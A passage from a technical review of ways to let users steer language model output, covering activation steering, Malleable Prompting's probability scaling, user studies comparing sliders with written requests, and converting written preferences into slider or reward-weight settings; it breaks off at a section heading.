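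Mallavarapu and Gu chose these limits by reading outputs at settings from −3 to 3. To choose the layer, they tried six layers on four prompts and had Llama 3 8B Instruct judge whether the two ends of each slider differed as labelled and whether the text stayed fluent. Layers 18 to 24 worked best, with no clear winner. The judge saw only the two extremes, so the test did not measure whether the steps in between are even.

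### Scaling the effect of a phrase

The second mechanism changes the next-token probabilities instead of the activations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it Malleable Prompting in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*. The user selects a phrase in a prompt, such as "formal" or "funny", and turns it into a slider.

At each step, the system runs the model on the text so far twice, once with the phrase a in the prompt and once without it. For each possible next token x, it computes

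F(x) = log p(x | with a) − log p(x | without a)

A positive F means that the phrase makes the token more likely. The slider sets a number λ, and the system uses

log p_λ(x) = log p(x | without a) + λF(x)

and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 the model writes as if the phrase were in the prompt in the ordinary way.

Suppose the model has written "Your kidney function is" and the next token can only be "reduced" or "poor". In this invented example, their probabilities are 80% and 20% without the phrase "be blunt", and 50% each with it. Then F is log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for "reduced" and log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for "poor". The phrase raises the odds of "poor" against "reduced" from 1:4 to 1:1, so each unit of λ multiplies those odds by 4.

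| λ | Odds of "poor" against "reduced" | Probability of "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0625 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 16 | 94% |
| 4 | 64 | 98% |

The first two units above zero each add 30 percentage points to the probability, the third adds 14 and the fourth adds 4. Any such slider must level off eventually, because a token's probability can't exceed 100%.

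The formula can also be written as a product, with p_λ(x) proportional to p(x | with a)^λ · p(x | without a)^(1−λ). This is multi-objective decoding with two copies of the same model, one with the phrase and one without, weighted λ and 1 − λ, respectively. At λ = 3 the weights are 3 and −2, so the system extrapolates beyond what the model would write under either prompt.

Only qualities that come in degrees get a slider from 0 to 3. For yes-or-no features such as a table, a toggle switches λ between 0 and 1. For choices and counts, such as the audience or the number of paragraphs, the system replaces the words in the prompt.

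### The calibration test

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with the easiest way to give a model a number, writing it in the prompt, as in "formality: 2/7". They used Qwen3-8B, 100 real writing requests and 35 qualities, controlled one, two or three at a time. An LLM judge rated how strongly each answer showed the quality, on the same 1 to 7 scale as the control, and the researchers fitted a line to the ratings. A slope of 1 would mean that each step on the control raised the rating by one point.

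The average slope was 0.61 for Malleable Prompting and 0.32 for ratings in the prompt, so moving the control from one end to the other changed the judged intensity by about 3.7 points with Malleable Prompting and 1.9 with ratings, where the ideal is 6. With a different judge, the slopes were 0.58 and 0.31. Three of the researchers also rated 126 answers, and their agreement with the first judge was only moderate (κ = 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A judge that avoids the ends of its scale would lower both slopes, so the comparison between the methods is more reliable than how far either slope is from the ideal of 1.

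The test covers a much wider range than the slider that users get, with seven settings at λ = −10, −6.7, −3.3, 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10. The effect grew until about 3.3 and then levelled off, so Zhang and colleagues ended the slider at 3. But 3.3 was the lowest setting tested above zero, so 0 was the only one of the slider's seven positions (0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 3) that the test included. A slope fitted from −10 to 10 can't show whether a step from 1 to 1.5 has the same effect as a step from 2 to 2.5. Their printed examples do show gradual change. An announcement of a campus event gains exclamation marks at λ = 1 and begins "Get ready to celebrate, connect, and make a difference" at λ = 3.

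The judge rated intensity only. Unlike Bo and colleagues, the researchers report no measure of whether the text stayed fluent at high settings.

Results also differed between qualities. The slope for "tense" rose from 0.10 with ratings in the prompt to 0.99 with the slider, and the slope for "anger" rose from 0.17 to 0.81. The prompt worked better for five qualities, including "friendly" (0.34 against 0.10 for the slider) and "warmth" (0.40 against 0.25). One possible reason is that an assistant model is friendly by default, so adding "be friendly" barely changes its probabilities and leaves little for λ to multiply. If so, the slider works best with phrases that change the model's default behavior, and it would suit a patient who wants bluntness better than one who wants more warmth.

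### Highlights that show what a slider did

The same calculation can show which words a slider influenced. For each token in the answer, the system divides the token's probability at the current settings by its probability with that slider at zero. It highlights the token in green if the ratio is above 1.1 and in red if it is below 0.9. The model produced the red tokens even though the slider made them less likely.

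To test the highlights, Zhang and colleagues kept an answer fixed, moved one slider from λ = 3.3 to 10, −3.3 or −10, and checked whether each token's probability changed in the direction its colour implied. The probability did so for 81.4% of highlighted tokens and 67.2% of neutral ones. When they moved a different slider, the highlights were correct only 60.8% of the time, so the colours are specific to their slider. Green highlights were correct 85.1% of the time, but red ones were correct only 58.1% of the time, a lower rate than for neutral tokens.

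Some of this success follows from the formula. The logarithm of a token's probability is a linear function of λ minus the logarithm of the rescaling constant, and that second logarithm is convex in λ. As λ rises, a word can therefore become more likely and then less likely, when a stronger word overtakes it, but it can't become less likely and then more likely. A green word is more likely at 3.3 than at 0, so it must also be more likely at 3.3 than at any negative setting. So green highlights are certain to be correct for two of the three moves in the test, and red highlights only for the move up to 10.

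If the three moves count equally, green highlights were right about 55% of the time on the one move whose outcome arithmetic did not determine, and red highlights were right about 37% of the time on the other two. A green highlight is therefore good evidence that a word depends on the slider, but weak evidence of what will happen to the word if the user pushes the slider higher.

### Compared with weights on reward axes

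The three systems need far less preparation than a policy conditioned on reward weights, but they need more access to the model while it writes.

| | Prepared for each dimension | Needed while the model writes | Meaning of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on reward axes | A reward model, then training | Depends on the method; sometimes only the prompt | Importance relative to the other axes |
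| Bo and colleagues | Contrasting examples and a vector | Activations in 16 to 32 layers | Distance along a direction, in the model's own units |
| Mallavarapu and Gu | Nothing in advance; 30 drafts per prompt | Activations in one layer | Distance relative to the size of the state |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | Next-token probabilities, and two runs of the model plus one per slider or toggle | Multiple of a phrase's normal effect |

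Bo and colleagues could not use larger, closed models because they needed the activations, and Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B for a similar reason. A company that runs its own model could offer either kind of slider, but an outside developer who can only send prompts and receive text could not build one. MAESTRO requires full access only to train the policy, after which anyone can set the weights by typing them.

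Reward training also ties the number to scores for plainness, and its KL penalty limits drift. A steering vector or a scaled phrase only pushes the model towards whatever it associates with "plain". Nobody has checked whether the result explains the letter better, and only the slider's range limits drift.

A user who raises one reward weight has to lower another, but can set all of these sliders to the maximum at once. The sliders then interfere with each other if their vectors overlap. DimSteer's discovered directions are at right angles to one another, but the vector for a dimension the user types in may not be at right angles to them. If it has a cosine of 0.6 with a discovered direction, moving its slider by 1 also moves the model 0.6 along that direction. Bo and colleagues tested two vectors together, cuisine and age, and found only slightly weaker effects at extreme settings, but they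 had chosen that pair because it overlapped least.

In Malleable Prompting, the system works out each phrase's effect separately and adds the effects up. If "be blunt" and "be brief" each multiply the odds of "poor" by 4, two sliders at 1 multiply them by 16, although the model might shift much less if both phrases stood in one prompt. The calibration test shows some loss of control as sliders accumulate:

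| Qualities controlled at once | Slope, ratings in the prompt | Slope, Malleable Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that qualities such as "funny" and "professional" can't be fully separated, and describe their sliders as handles that depend on the context. Opposed qualities are a particular problem because their effects can cancel. Suppose "be warm" multiplies the odds that an answer opens with "I'm sorry" by 4, and "be blunt" divides them by 4. With both sliders at 2, that opening is as likely as it is with neither slider. A patient who wants bad news delivered kindly needs warmth in the first sentence and bluntness in the second, but each slider acts with the same strength on every word.

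## What people achieve with sliders and with written requests

Technical tests of sliders measure how a text changes when a number changes. They don't measure whether a person can work out which change to make and find the setting that produces it. Someone who types a request has a similar problem, because they also have to know which change they want and then describe that change in words.

### Why a good request is hard to write

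Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably get a generic toast. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) compares this request with a longer one, which says that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and asks for five heartwarming minutes with some humour and a line about golf. The person who typed the short request may have wanted all of that.

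Subramonyam and colleagues build on an older theory about software by the design researcher Donald Norman. He described a gulf of execution, where people don't know which action will do what they want, and a gulf of evaluation, where they can't interpret what the program did. A menu narrows the first gulf by listing the possible actions. Chatbot users don't have to search a menu, but they have to form the whole intention themselves and put it into words. Subramonyam and colleagues call the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that gets a good answer the gulf of envisioning.

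They divide it into three gaps, and the patient with the hospital letter could face all of them. The patient may not realise that a model can adapt an explanation for a particular reader (the capability gap). The patient may feel that something is wrong with the first answer but not think of the word "softened" (the instruction gap). And the patient may not foresee that asking for plain words could remove the kidney figures they need for the next appointment (the intentionality gap).

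Subramonyam and colleagues did not test the theory on users, but studies of less experienced users support parts of it. *Why Johnny can't prompt* (2023) examined how people without AI expertise design prompts. According to *PEDAL* (2026), a paper on sharing prompts for teaching and research, they often failed because they relied on their experience of instructing other people. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), ten of 16 participants who needed help with software began with a generic question, such as how to animate in PowerPoint. The interface offered advice on writing prompts, but participants called the advice unnecessary because they found it faster to try a prompt and revise it.

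In the largest of these studies, *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 120 beginning programmers were given problems at their own level. They struggled to write and edit prompts, even though the system automatically checked whether the resulting code was correct, and their prompting did not observably improve during the study.

*Substance Beats Style* (2024) studied prompts that 80 beginning programmers wrote in early 2023. The prompts failed because they lacked information, and their wording mattered much less. The students had written them for an older model, but they were still difficult for Llama 3.1 70B.

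Results from programming may not carry over to a hospital letter, because no automatic test can check whether the letter is right. The difference between missing information and poor wording still matters for sliders. A slider labelled "bluntness" can help a patient who can't find the word for the tone they want, but the patient can't use it to tell the model that a nine-year-old will read the letter.

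### Three experiments

Three studies from 2026 compared sliders with written requests. Every participant in each study used both, so the researchers could compare people with themselves.

Bo and colleagues asked 14 people to plan gifts, a holiday, a restaurant meal and home-cooked recipes. Each task involved one preference, such as budget or luxury gifts, and participants first rated their own preference on a scale from 1 to 10. They then did one task with each of four chatbots:

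- The first accepted only written messages.
- The second added a slider from −100 to 100.
- The third asked participants to choose between pairs of answers before the conversation and computed a setting from their choices.
- The fourth changed the setting during the conversation, so that a complaint about high prices moved it towards budget.

The third chatbot finds a setting by narrowing a range. Suppose it shows answers written at −60 and 60, and a participant slightly prefers the second. The system moves the first setting halfway towards the other, to 0, and shows a new pair. If the participant now slightly prefers the first answer, the system lowers the setting of 60 to 30. Once the two answers seem about equally good, the conversation starts at the average of the two settings, 15.

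Zhang and colleagues had 12 people reproduce finished texts, because people given a vague writing task may accept the first draft. The texts were an email and an explanation, each in three versions that differed in qualities such as audience, tone and format. Participants reproduced one text in an ordinary chat and the other with a prompt whose phrases they could turn into sliders, toggles and menus. They had 15 minutes per text and could not edit the output by hand. Raters checked whether each result had the four qualities of its target.

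Mallavarapu and Gu asked 16 people to revise drafts of two descriptive passages, two workplace messages and one text of their own choice. Each participant did all five tasks twice, once by typing instructions and once with sliders that DimSteer derives from a model's own drafts.

| | Bo and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Mallavarapu and Gu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14, of whom 7 used AI daily | 12, all daily users | 16, of whom 13 used AI daily for writing |
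| Model | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Measure | Correlation between stated preference and answers | Target qualities met, out of 4 | Median self-rated success out of 7, and average time per task |
| Written requests alone | 0.11 | 3.31 | 6, in 5.7 minutes |
| With sliders | 0.46 | 3.61 | 6, in 3.2 minutes |

### How close the texts came to what people wanted

Bo and colleagues scored answers by their similarity to Yelp reviews, as in their technical tests. The correlation between these scores and participants' stated preferences was 0.59 for the chatbot with the calibration step, 0.46 for the slider, 0.26 for the chatbot that learned from the conversation and 0.11 for written messages alone. The first two correlations were statistically significant, and the researchers describe the evidence cautiously.

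The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values below 0.001 suggest. The researchers calculated the correlations over turns of conversation, and several turns from one person aren't independent. With 14 independent people, a correlation of 0.46 would have a p-value of about 0.10. The researchers also left out the first two turns for the two chatbots that started without a setting, to give those chatbots time to adapt. At least one conversation with the prompting chatbot lasted only two turns, so a participant satisfied that quickly would not have counted in its favour.

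The calibration result is also hard to explain. If the calibrated setting had brought the answers closer to people's preferences, it should have predicted the answers, but its correlation with them was only 0.04. Bo and colleagues describe a participant whose calibration ended at −75, far towards budget, but who then repeatedly asked for more luxurious options. Participants seem to have corrected the chatbot in writing, so their messages probably contributed to the 0.59.

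But participants using the prompting chatbot could have written the same messages, and their correlation was 0.11. Perhaps seeing pairs of contrasting answers helped people work out what to ask for. With so few participants, chance could also account for much of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues' measure is easier to interpret. Averages of 3.61 and 3.31 over 36 texts correspond to 130 and 119 of 144 target qualities, so participants gained an average of about one quality out of 12 (p = 0.036). The raters didn't know which interface had been used for each text. The researchers had also used the ordinary chat to help write the target texts, which should have made the targets reachable by prompting.

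However, each target was defined by the same kinds of preference that the widgets control. Participants could also see the finished target, which removes part of the gulf of envisioning. The study therefore measures how well people can reach a known goal, and it can't show whether sliders help a patient who doesn't yet know what kind of explanation would be useful.

Mallavarapu and Gu did not measure the final texts in a comparable way. Their participants rated their success at a median of 6 out of 7 with both interfaces, and ratings of how well the text matched what they had in mind did not differ reliably either. These ratings don't establish that the texts were equally good, because a person can be satisfied with a text that independent readers would consider worse.

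### Effort, and changes people had not thought of

The clearest difference in Mallavarapu and Gu's study is in effort. Median ratings of mental demand were 2 out of 7 with sliders and 5 with written instructions, and all 16 participants gave the sliders the lower rating. Ratings were also lower with sliders for frustration (2 versus 5) and effort (2 versus 6).

Participants were faster with sliders even though they made more changes, with a median of 4.5 slider movements per task compared with 3.5 written instructions. Each change took roughly 0.7 minutes with sliders and 1.6 with instructions. These times include the wait of about 15 seconds while the model rewrote the draft after each slider movement. Much of the time saved probably came from not having to compose a sentence.

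Average times were surprisingly uniform, at 3.0 to 3.5 minutes per task with sliders and 5.3 to 6.2 minutes with instructions. People differ a lot in how long they spend on a draft, so something in the procedure may have determined how long they took. The time saved would probably vary more in ordinary writing.

All 16 participants also agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted to make, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One participant wanted a description of a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, but had no word for the effect until they recognised it in a slider labelled "Dissonance".

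Other examples are less convincing. Before seeing the sliders, one participant wanted a message to be "more straight to the point", and then recognised "Directness" as the right control. But "make this more straight to the point" is already a good written instruction. Mallavarapu and Gu asked everyone to state their intended changes before the sliders appeared, so they could have counted how many sliders suggested changes that participants had not already mentioned. They report examples instead, and the figure of 15 out of 16 comes from what participants believed afterwards.

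A small follow-up suggests a lower figure. Eight other people judged slider labels for the four shared tasks without knowing whether DimSteer had discovered them or the chat model GPT-5.6 Luna had suggested them. They considered 28 of 96 DimSteer labels both useful and unexpected, compared with 16 of 96 from the chat model. The two sources produced about the same number of useful labels, 78 from DimSteer and 81 from the chat model. Searching the model's activations may therefore add some surprising options, but a developer could get many useful ones by asking a chat model for a list.

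Suggestions were also popular in Zhang and colleagues' study, where all 12 participants valued a feature that can add preferences to a short prompt. For example, it can turn a request for a blog post into a request for a funny one with a comparison table. Participants rated the whole system 6.00 out of 7 for discovering new preferences, against 3.08 for the ordinary chat, which lacked this feature.

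### Control and side effects

Less effort did not always make people feel more in control. In Mallavarapu and Gu's study, nine participants felt more in control with sliders and seven with written instructions. Eight said they would use sliders for their own writing, and eight said they would use instructions. With only 16 participants, that even split is consistent with anywhere from about 25% to 75% of people preferring sliders, so the study is too small to show which interface people generally prefer. Participants who preferred instructions mentioned the freedom to explain exactly what they wanted.

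The sliders' side effects may have contributed. Participants generally agreed that the labels described what the sliders did, but they were much less sure that the sliders changed nothing else. Their median rating on that second question was 4.5, which was not significantly different from the scale's midpoint of 4 (p = 0.074). Thirteen of the 16 participants used a view that marked the changes in the text, and nine kept it open throughout. A patient who turns up "Directness" on a hospital letter would need a similar view, because the slider might also remove a caveat.

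Bo and colleagues found no reliable differences between the chatbots in participants' satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of using them again. Participants expected the three steerable chatbots to remember their preferences better, but no one returned for a second session, so the study did not test this.

The researchers then identified each person's favourite, the chatbot they were most likely to use again. Six people favoured the slider, five the chatbot that learned from conversation and three the calibrated one. Nobody favoured the prompting chatbot, which relied on written messages alone. That would happen only about 2% of the time if people chose at random among the four. People rated their favourites significantly more satisfying than the prompting chatbot, but that result was likely because the researchers had already selected each person's favourite.

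In contrast, Zhang and colleagues' participants rated their sense of control at 6.25 with widgets and 4.08 without them. The widget system also had suggested preferences, a graph of earlier versions and highlights showing each widget's influence, which the ordinary chat lacked, so the ratings apply to the whole system. The difference in ratings was much larger than the difference in how many target qualities people achieved.

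Participants created 530 widgets, of which 277 were sliders, and just over half of the sliders controlled tone. They used toggles mostly to include or exclude content, and chose the audience mainly from menus. After creating the widgets, they made 86% of their adjustments to sliders, so people seem to use sliders for qualities that need several attempts to get right.

One participant who asked the ordinary chat for a shorter text wanted about 50% of the length but got 20%, and could only try to correct this by adding more degree words. Even with sliders, another participant had to try the maximum for a quality such as "professional" before they could interpret the middle settings.

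### What limits the comparison

The three studies had 42 participants, most of whom used AI tools every day. Zhang and colleagues' participants were 24 to 37 years old and rated their prompting skill at about 5 out of 7. All of Mallavarapu and Gu's participants had experience writing prompts, and 11 of the 16 were under 25. Regular users should have less trouble with written requests than novices, so the studies may understate how much sliders could help novices. But they may also overstate it, since regular users know they can test a control and undo the change.

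The studies used small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Testing both interfaces on the same model makes the comparison fair. But in practice, someone who types requests can choose a much stronger model that has no sliders, and that model would probably follow a request like "a bit less formal" more reliably. None of the studies compared sliders on a small model with written requests to a leading one.

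The tasks also suited the sliders. Bo and colleagues built each task around the one dimension the slider controlled, and described their prompting chatbot as a relatively weak baseline because it didn't help users express preferences. Mallavarapu and Gu chose tasks where the content already existed and the style needed work. They told participants in the slider condition to rely on the sliders, although DimSteer also accepts written instructions. This isolates the effect of the sliders, but several participants wanted to use both, and the study can't show how well that works.

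No session in the three studies lasted longer than about 90 minutes, so the studies can't show whether people still adjust the sliders after a month, or whether they forget a setting that no longer suits them. Someone who sets a chatbot to "budget" for a week of shopping might still get cheap suggestions for an anniversary dinner long afterwards.

### Images and recommendations

*PromptCharm* (2024) offers similar controls for image generators, letting users change how strongly particular words in a prompt affect the picture. In one of its user studies, 12 people tried to reproduce target images with PromptCharm, a plain text editor and another prompting tool. The researchers used an automatic measure of image similarity, rather than raters, to compare the results with the targets. But like Zhang and colleagues' study, this one is limited because it gave people a goal they would otherwise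 have had to imagine.

*SemanticSlider3D* (2026) had participants think of their own design scenarios, generate 3D objects and make sliders for qualities they chose. After each slider, the researchers asked whether the result fitted the participant's expectations. The study had no condition with written requests alone, so it can show how people use sliders they have named themselves but not whether they do better with them than with written requests.

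Recommender systems, which suggest films, products or articles, have a longer history of user controls than language models do. Bo and colleagues cite studies going back to 2012 as evidence that users value explicit control over recommendations. However, people can value a control without getting better recommendations from it.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) measured how well a model's decisions matched a person's preferences after the person had expressed them in different ways. For recommending content, models did significantly better when they asked people questions, particularly open-ended ones, than when they learned from examples that people had labelled. This supports using language rather than ratings, but the comparison did not include sliders.

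### Who gains from which interface

Novices may benefit from controls that name possible changes, especially if they lack the words to ask for them. Four of Zhang and colleagues' participants said that, as non-native English speakers, they found it hard to express or even know what they wanted. Ravera and Gena (2025) argue in *On the usability of generative AI* that a written prompt conveys only a small part of what a user has in mind. They propose an optional panel beside the chat with eight tones and eight styles to choose from.

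A panel of tone sliders covers only some of what users leave unstated. Beginning programmers left out information about the task, and a novice asking about a hospital letter might leave out their age, their other illnesses or the question they most want answered. Novices may also misread a slider. One of Bo and colleagues' participants objected that the number depended on how the chatbot understood the preference, which might differ from how the user understood it. The three slider studies had too few inexperienced participants to show how often novices misread sliders.

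Experienced users seem to want both interfaces for different jobs. Eight of Zhang and colleagues' 12 participants preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks, where creating a widget is extra work. Eleven preferred the widgets for writing that depends on style, and seven for templates they would reuse. Five went back to editing the prompt when no widget covered the quality they wanted. Mallavarapu and Gu similarly recommend language for structural and factual changes and sliders for adjusting style.

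Some people prefer not to adjust settings themselves. Five of Bo and colleagues' 14 participants favoured the chatbot that learned from conversation, and some described it as more natural. But it matched preferences less well than the slider, scoring 0.26 against 0.46, which the researchers attribute to its simple rule for interpreting complaints. Some participants disliked being unable to correct what it had learned, one felt judged by it, and others wanted to edit the setting. People who prefer not to use a slider may still need access to one when the system guesses wrong.

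Having a model ask users about their preferences may work better than having users describe them in a prompt. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, methods in which the model asked users questions or showed them examples beat user-written prompts in six of ten settings, and in seven of ten when the measure accounted for the length of the interaction. Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts in every setting, although the moral reasoning sample was too small to tell whether the difference there was significant. Participants found these methods no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt.

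Yes-or-no questions, pairs of sample answers and sliders with suggested labels all let people react to an option that someone else has put into words. This may explain more of the benefit than the numeric scale does. Researchers could test this by comparing DimSteer's sliders with a chatbot that offers the same changes as written suggestions, using the same model and tasks. If people did equally well with both, a hospital could help its patients without access to a model's activations, by showing them two versions of the opening sentence and asking which they prefer.

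## Turning written preferences into settings

If people find it easier to react to an option than to describe what they want, a system can let them write a request as usual and then show them settings. A language model reads the request and fills in the sliders, menus or weights that steer the answer, and the user can adjust or save them.

To turn written preferences into settings, the system finds the phrases that express a preference, matches each one to a control, chooses a value, and keeps anything that fits no control as text. Suppose a hospital's panel has sliders for plainness and warmth, each from 0 to 10, and a length setting as a percentage of the usual answer. The patient's sentence might be translated like this.

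| Phrase | Control | Value | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explain my test results" | None | None | This is the task |
| "in plain words" | Plainness | 8 | The direction is clear, the amount is not |
| "slightly shorter than usual" | Length | 90% | A guess; 80% would also fit |
| "do not soften bad news unless I say my daughter is reading" | None | Kept as text | No control covers it |

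The last row is the easiest to get wrong. A system that had to match every phrase to a control would probably turn warmth down, which misreads the request and drops the exception. If it split the sentence at "unless", it would keep an unconditional rule and might treat the daughter as part of the task.

### Finding the phrases and choosing a widget

Zhang and colleagues built the first two steps into Malleable Prompting. GPT-5.3, a stronger model than the one that writes the answers, separates the task from the phrases that express preferences and sorts those phrases by the kind of value they hold.

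| Kind of value | Example | Widget | Effect of changing the widget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several options | "for domain experts" | Dropdown menu | New words replace the old ones in the prompt |
| A count | "3 paragraphs" | Stepper | A new number replaces the old one in the prompt |
| Present or absent | "Add a table" | Toggle | The system multiplies the phrase's effect by 0 or 1 |
| A degree | "funny" | Slider | The system multiplies the phrase's effect by 0 to 3 |

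Zhang and colleagues substitute options and counts because the model must follow these exactly. Scaling would not ensure that, because doubling the effect of "in 3 paragraphs" would make the model more likely to write three paragraphs, not six. "Funny" has no exact value to substitute, but its effect can be stronger or weaker, so scaling suits it.

A toggle works well for the patient's condition because turning it on makes the model write as if the whole sentence, including the exception, were in its prompt. This is only approximately true when other widgets are in use.

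Length can be a count ("under 200 words") or a degree ("concise"). "Slightly shorter than usual" would presumably become a slider. The request would then contain two amounts, because setting the slider to 2 doubles the effect of "slightly". Participants in the study made 72 widgets for length, of which 53 were sliders and 17 were steppers. They mostly treated length as a degree, although a stepper would have let them set a count.

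The user can correct the parser by selecting any phrase and choosing a different widget for it, or by turning a widget back into text. In the paper's example, a user comparing two phones gets one menu for "price and hardware" and splits it into two. The feature that adds preferences to a short prompt runs before the parsing, so a patient who wanted the opposite of reassurance but accepted a suggested "reassuring" without much thought would get a slider for "reassuring".

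### Matching a phrase to a control by its label

Matching is fairly easy with three controls, but much harder with hundreds. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a separate input for control signals. The 3-billion-parameter version has 844 control units, each described in words. To steer it towards a new concept, developers would normally fit values for these units from labelled texts.

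To avoid the fitting, Castillo and colleagues let the user describe the concept in one sentence and scored each unit by how similar its description was to that sentence. The resulting settings were almost unrelated to the fitted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. A correction trained on other concepts raised the similarity to only 0.41.

A control's label was thus a poor guide to its effect. This is probably less of a problem for reward axes, because each axis has a reward model trained to score the quality it is named for. Labels are more likely to mislead when someone finds a control inside a model and names it afterwards.

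### Choosing a number

The best evidence on error rates comes from outside chat. *LLMAP* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a route planner for people with several errands. A language model turns the request into a list of places, a time limit, any required order of visits, and two weights that sum to one. The weights set the relative importance of the quality of the places and a short distance. A conventional search algorithm then finds the route.

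To test the language model, Yuan and colleagues drew pairs of weights at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a request that implied the weights without stating a number, and twelve models tried to recover the weights. The table shows three of the twelve models.

| Model | Places | Time limit | Order of visits | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 86.1% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
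| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 98.1% | 99.8% | 89.4% |
| o1 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 99.7% | 90.3% |

The first three columns measure whether the model extracted the right items, and the last measures how similar its weights were to the true ones. Most models found the places almost perfectly, but weight similarity ranged from 77% to 91% across all models and both prompt styles.

The estimated weights were less precise than these percentages make them look. The models gave much the same estimate for any true weight from 0 to 0.3, estimates near 0.5 for middle values, and nearly the same estimate for any weight from 0.7 to 1. If the similarity is one minus the average error, a model that always answered 0.5 would score about 73%. A model that sorted requests into low, middle and high, and gave each group a single well-chosen value, would score about 91%, and the best models did no better.

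The sentences may have left out some of the information. If GPT-4o wrote "I'm in a hurry" for both 0.7 and 0.9, no reader could tell the two values apart. The test therefore combines the information lost in turning numbers into words with the information lost in turning words back into numbers. People who write their own requests also lose information when they put a preference into words, although they rarely start with a number in mind.

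In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used language models to convert written preferences into four weights between 0 and 1, for an efficient route, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. They compared the results with correct values that people had set by hand. Over 27 indoor scenes, the average error was 0.10 for Mistral Large 2.1, 0.14 for GPT-4o, 0.19 for GPT-4o mini and 0.44 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

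Gemini's error on the weight for distance from people was 0.81. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5, so the model must often have set this weight near the wrong end. A user who saw the weight would probably notice such a mistake, but might well miss an error of 0.1. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better.

### Weights for people who state no preference

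A system can also choose weights when the user has written only a task. In the Preference Orchestrator (November 2025), Liu and colleagues train the small network that does this, which they call the adapter, on answers that people preferred in existing comparisons. They assume that a preferred answer already has the right balance for its prompt. Each axis's reward model scores the answer, and the scores become target weights:

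w_k = exp(r_k / τ) / (exp(r₁ / τ) + … + exp(r_K / τ))

The number τ sets how strongly the highest score dominates the weights. If a preferred explanation of a hospital letter scores 1 for detail, 2 for plainness and 0.5 for warmth, then τ = 1 gives weights of 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14. The adapter learns to predict such weights from the prompt alone, so it doesn't need a preferred answer when someone uses it.

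The conversion treats a high score on an axis as a sign that the axis matters for the prompt, so the weights depend on each reward model's zero point. If the warmth model gave every answer one extra point, the weight on warmth would rise from 0.14 to 0.31. As the formula for the target policy showed, adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the best policy when the weights are fixed, but here it changes the weights.

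Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B on four axes (instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), and the adapter set the weights for each prompt. GPT-4o judged the results on three general benchmarks.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.0% | 48.5% | 7.71 |
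| Equal weights for every prompt | 41.4% | 44.2% | 7.20 |
| Best result among eight other methods | 44.1% | 62.0% | 7.97 |
| Weights from the adapter | 47.3% | 63.5% | 7.93 |

The adapter beat equal weights by 19 points on Arena-Hard, but equal weights were a weak baseline there because they did worse than fine-tuning alone. Compared with the best of the other methods, the adapter scored 3.2 and 1.5 points higher on the first two benchmarks and slightly lower on the third.

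In a second version, the policy's prompt includes the weights, so a user can still set them. The adapter only recommends weights for training and supplies defaults. On a dialogue task with the three objectives weighted equally, this version scored 0.47 on harmlessness, 1.28 on helpfulness and 1.03 on humour. Rewards-in-Context, which draws its training preferences at random, scored 0.03, 1.31 and 0.65.

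Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that adaptive weights beat fixed ones. As printed, the theorem gives a lower bound on how far each method falls short of the optimum. The adapter's bound shrinks as its training data grow, but the shortfall can be large even when its lower bound is small.

None of these tests measures whether the weights suit a particular person. Two patients who paste in the same letter get the same weights. If one of them adds "slightly shorter than usual", the adapter receives those words as part of the prompt, but its training doesn't teach it how to adjust the weights in response.

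### Keeping a condition

A single weight vector can't represent the exception about the daughter, but a system can store the exception as a rule and compute a new vector whenever the situation changes. Sethuraman and colleagues designed their robot this way. One model describes the scene from the camera image, including the type of room, the lighting and whether people are present. A second model turns the user's remark into a written rule with its conditions. A third model reads the stored rules and the current scene and produces the four weights.

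For the patient, the rule could be "State bad news directly; soften it if the patient has said that the daughter is reading." If the developer had built a control for softening, a model would check the conversation before each answer and set it. Otherwise, the rule would go to the policy as text.

The researchers tested the robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs for each setting. When asked to keep away from people, the robot increased its average distance from them in all three places, for example from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in the kitchen. The weights also reduced its speed there from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, which nobody had asked for. When asked instead to take an efficient route, the robot still kept 1.94 metres away from people.

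Rules can also introduce errors. Sethuraman and colleagues warn that if a model wrongly detects a person, the weights can change unexpectedly. A chatbot that wrongly concluded that the daughter was reading would soften the news without telling anyone. The robot's system also deletes old rules that contradict a new preference, and the researchers think it should ask the user first. Otherwise, a patient who wrote "be gentle with me today" could permanently lose the rule about bad news.

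### Written and graded settings in commercial products

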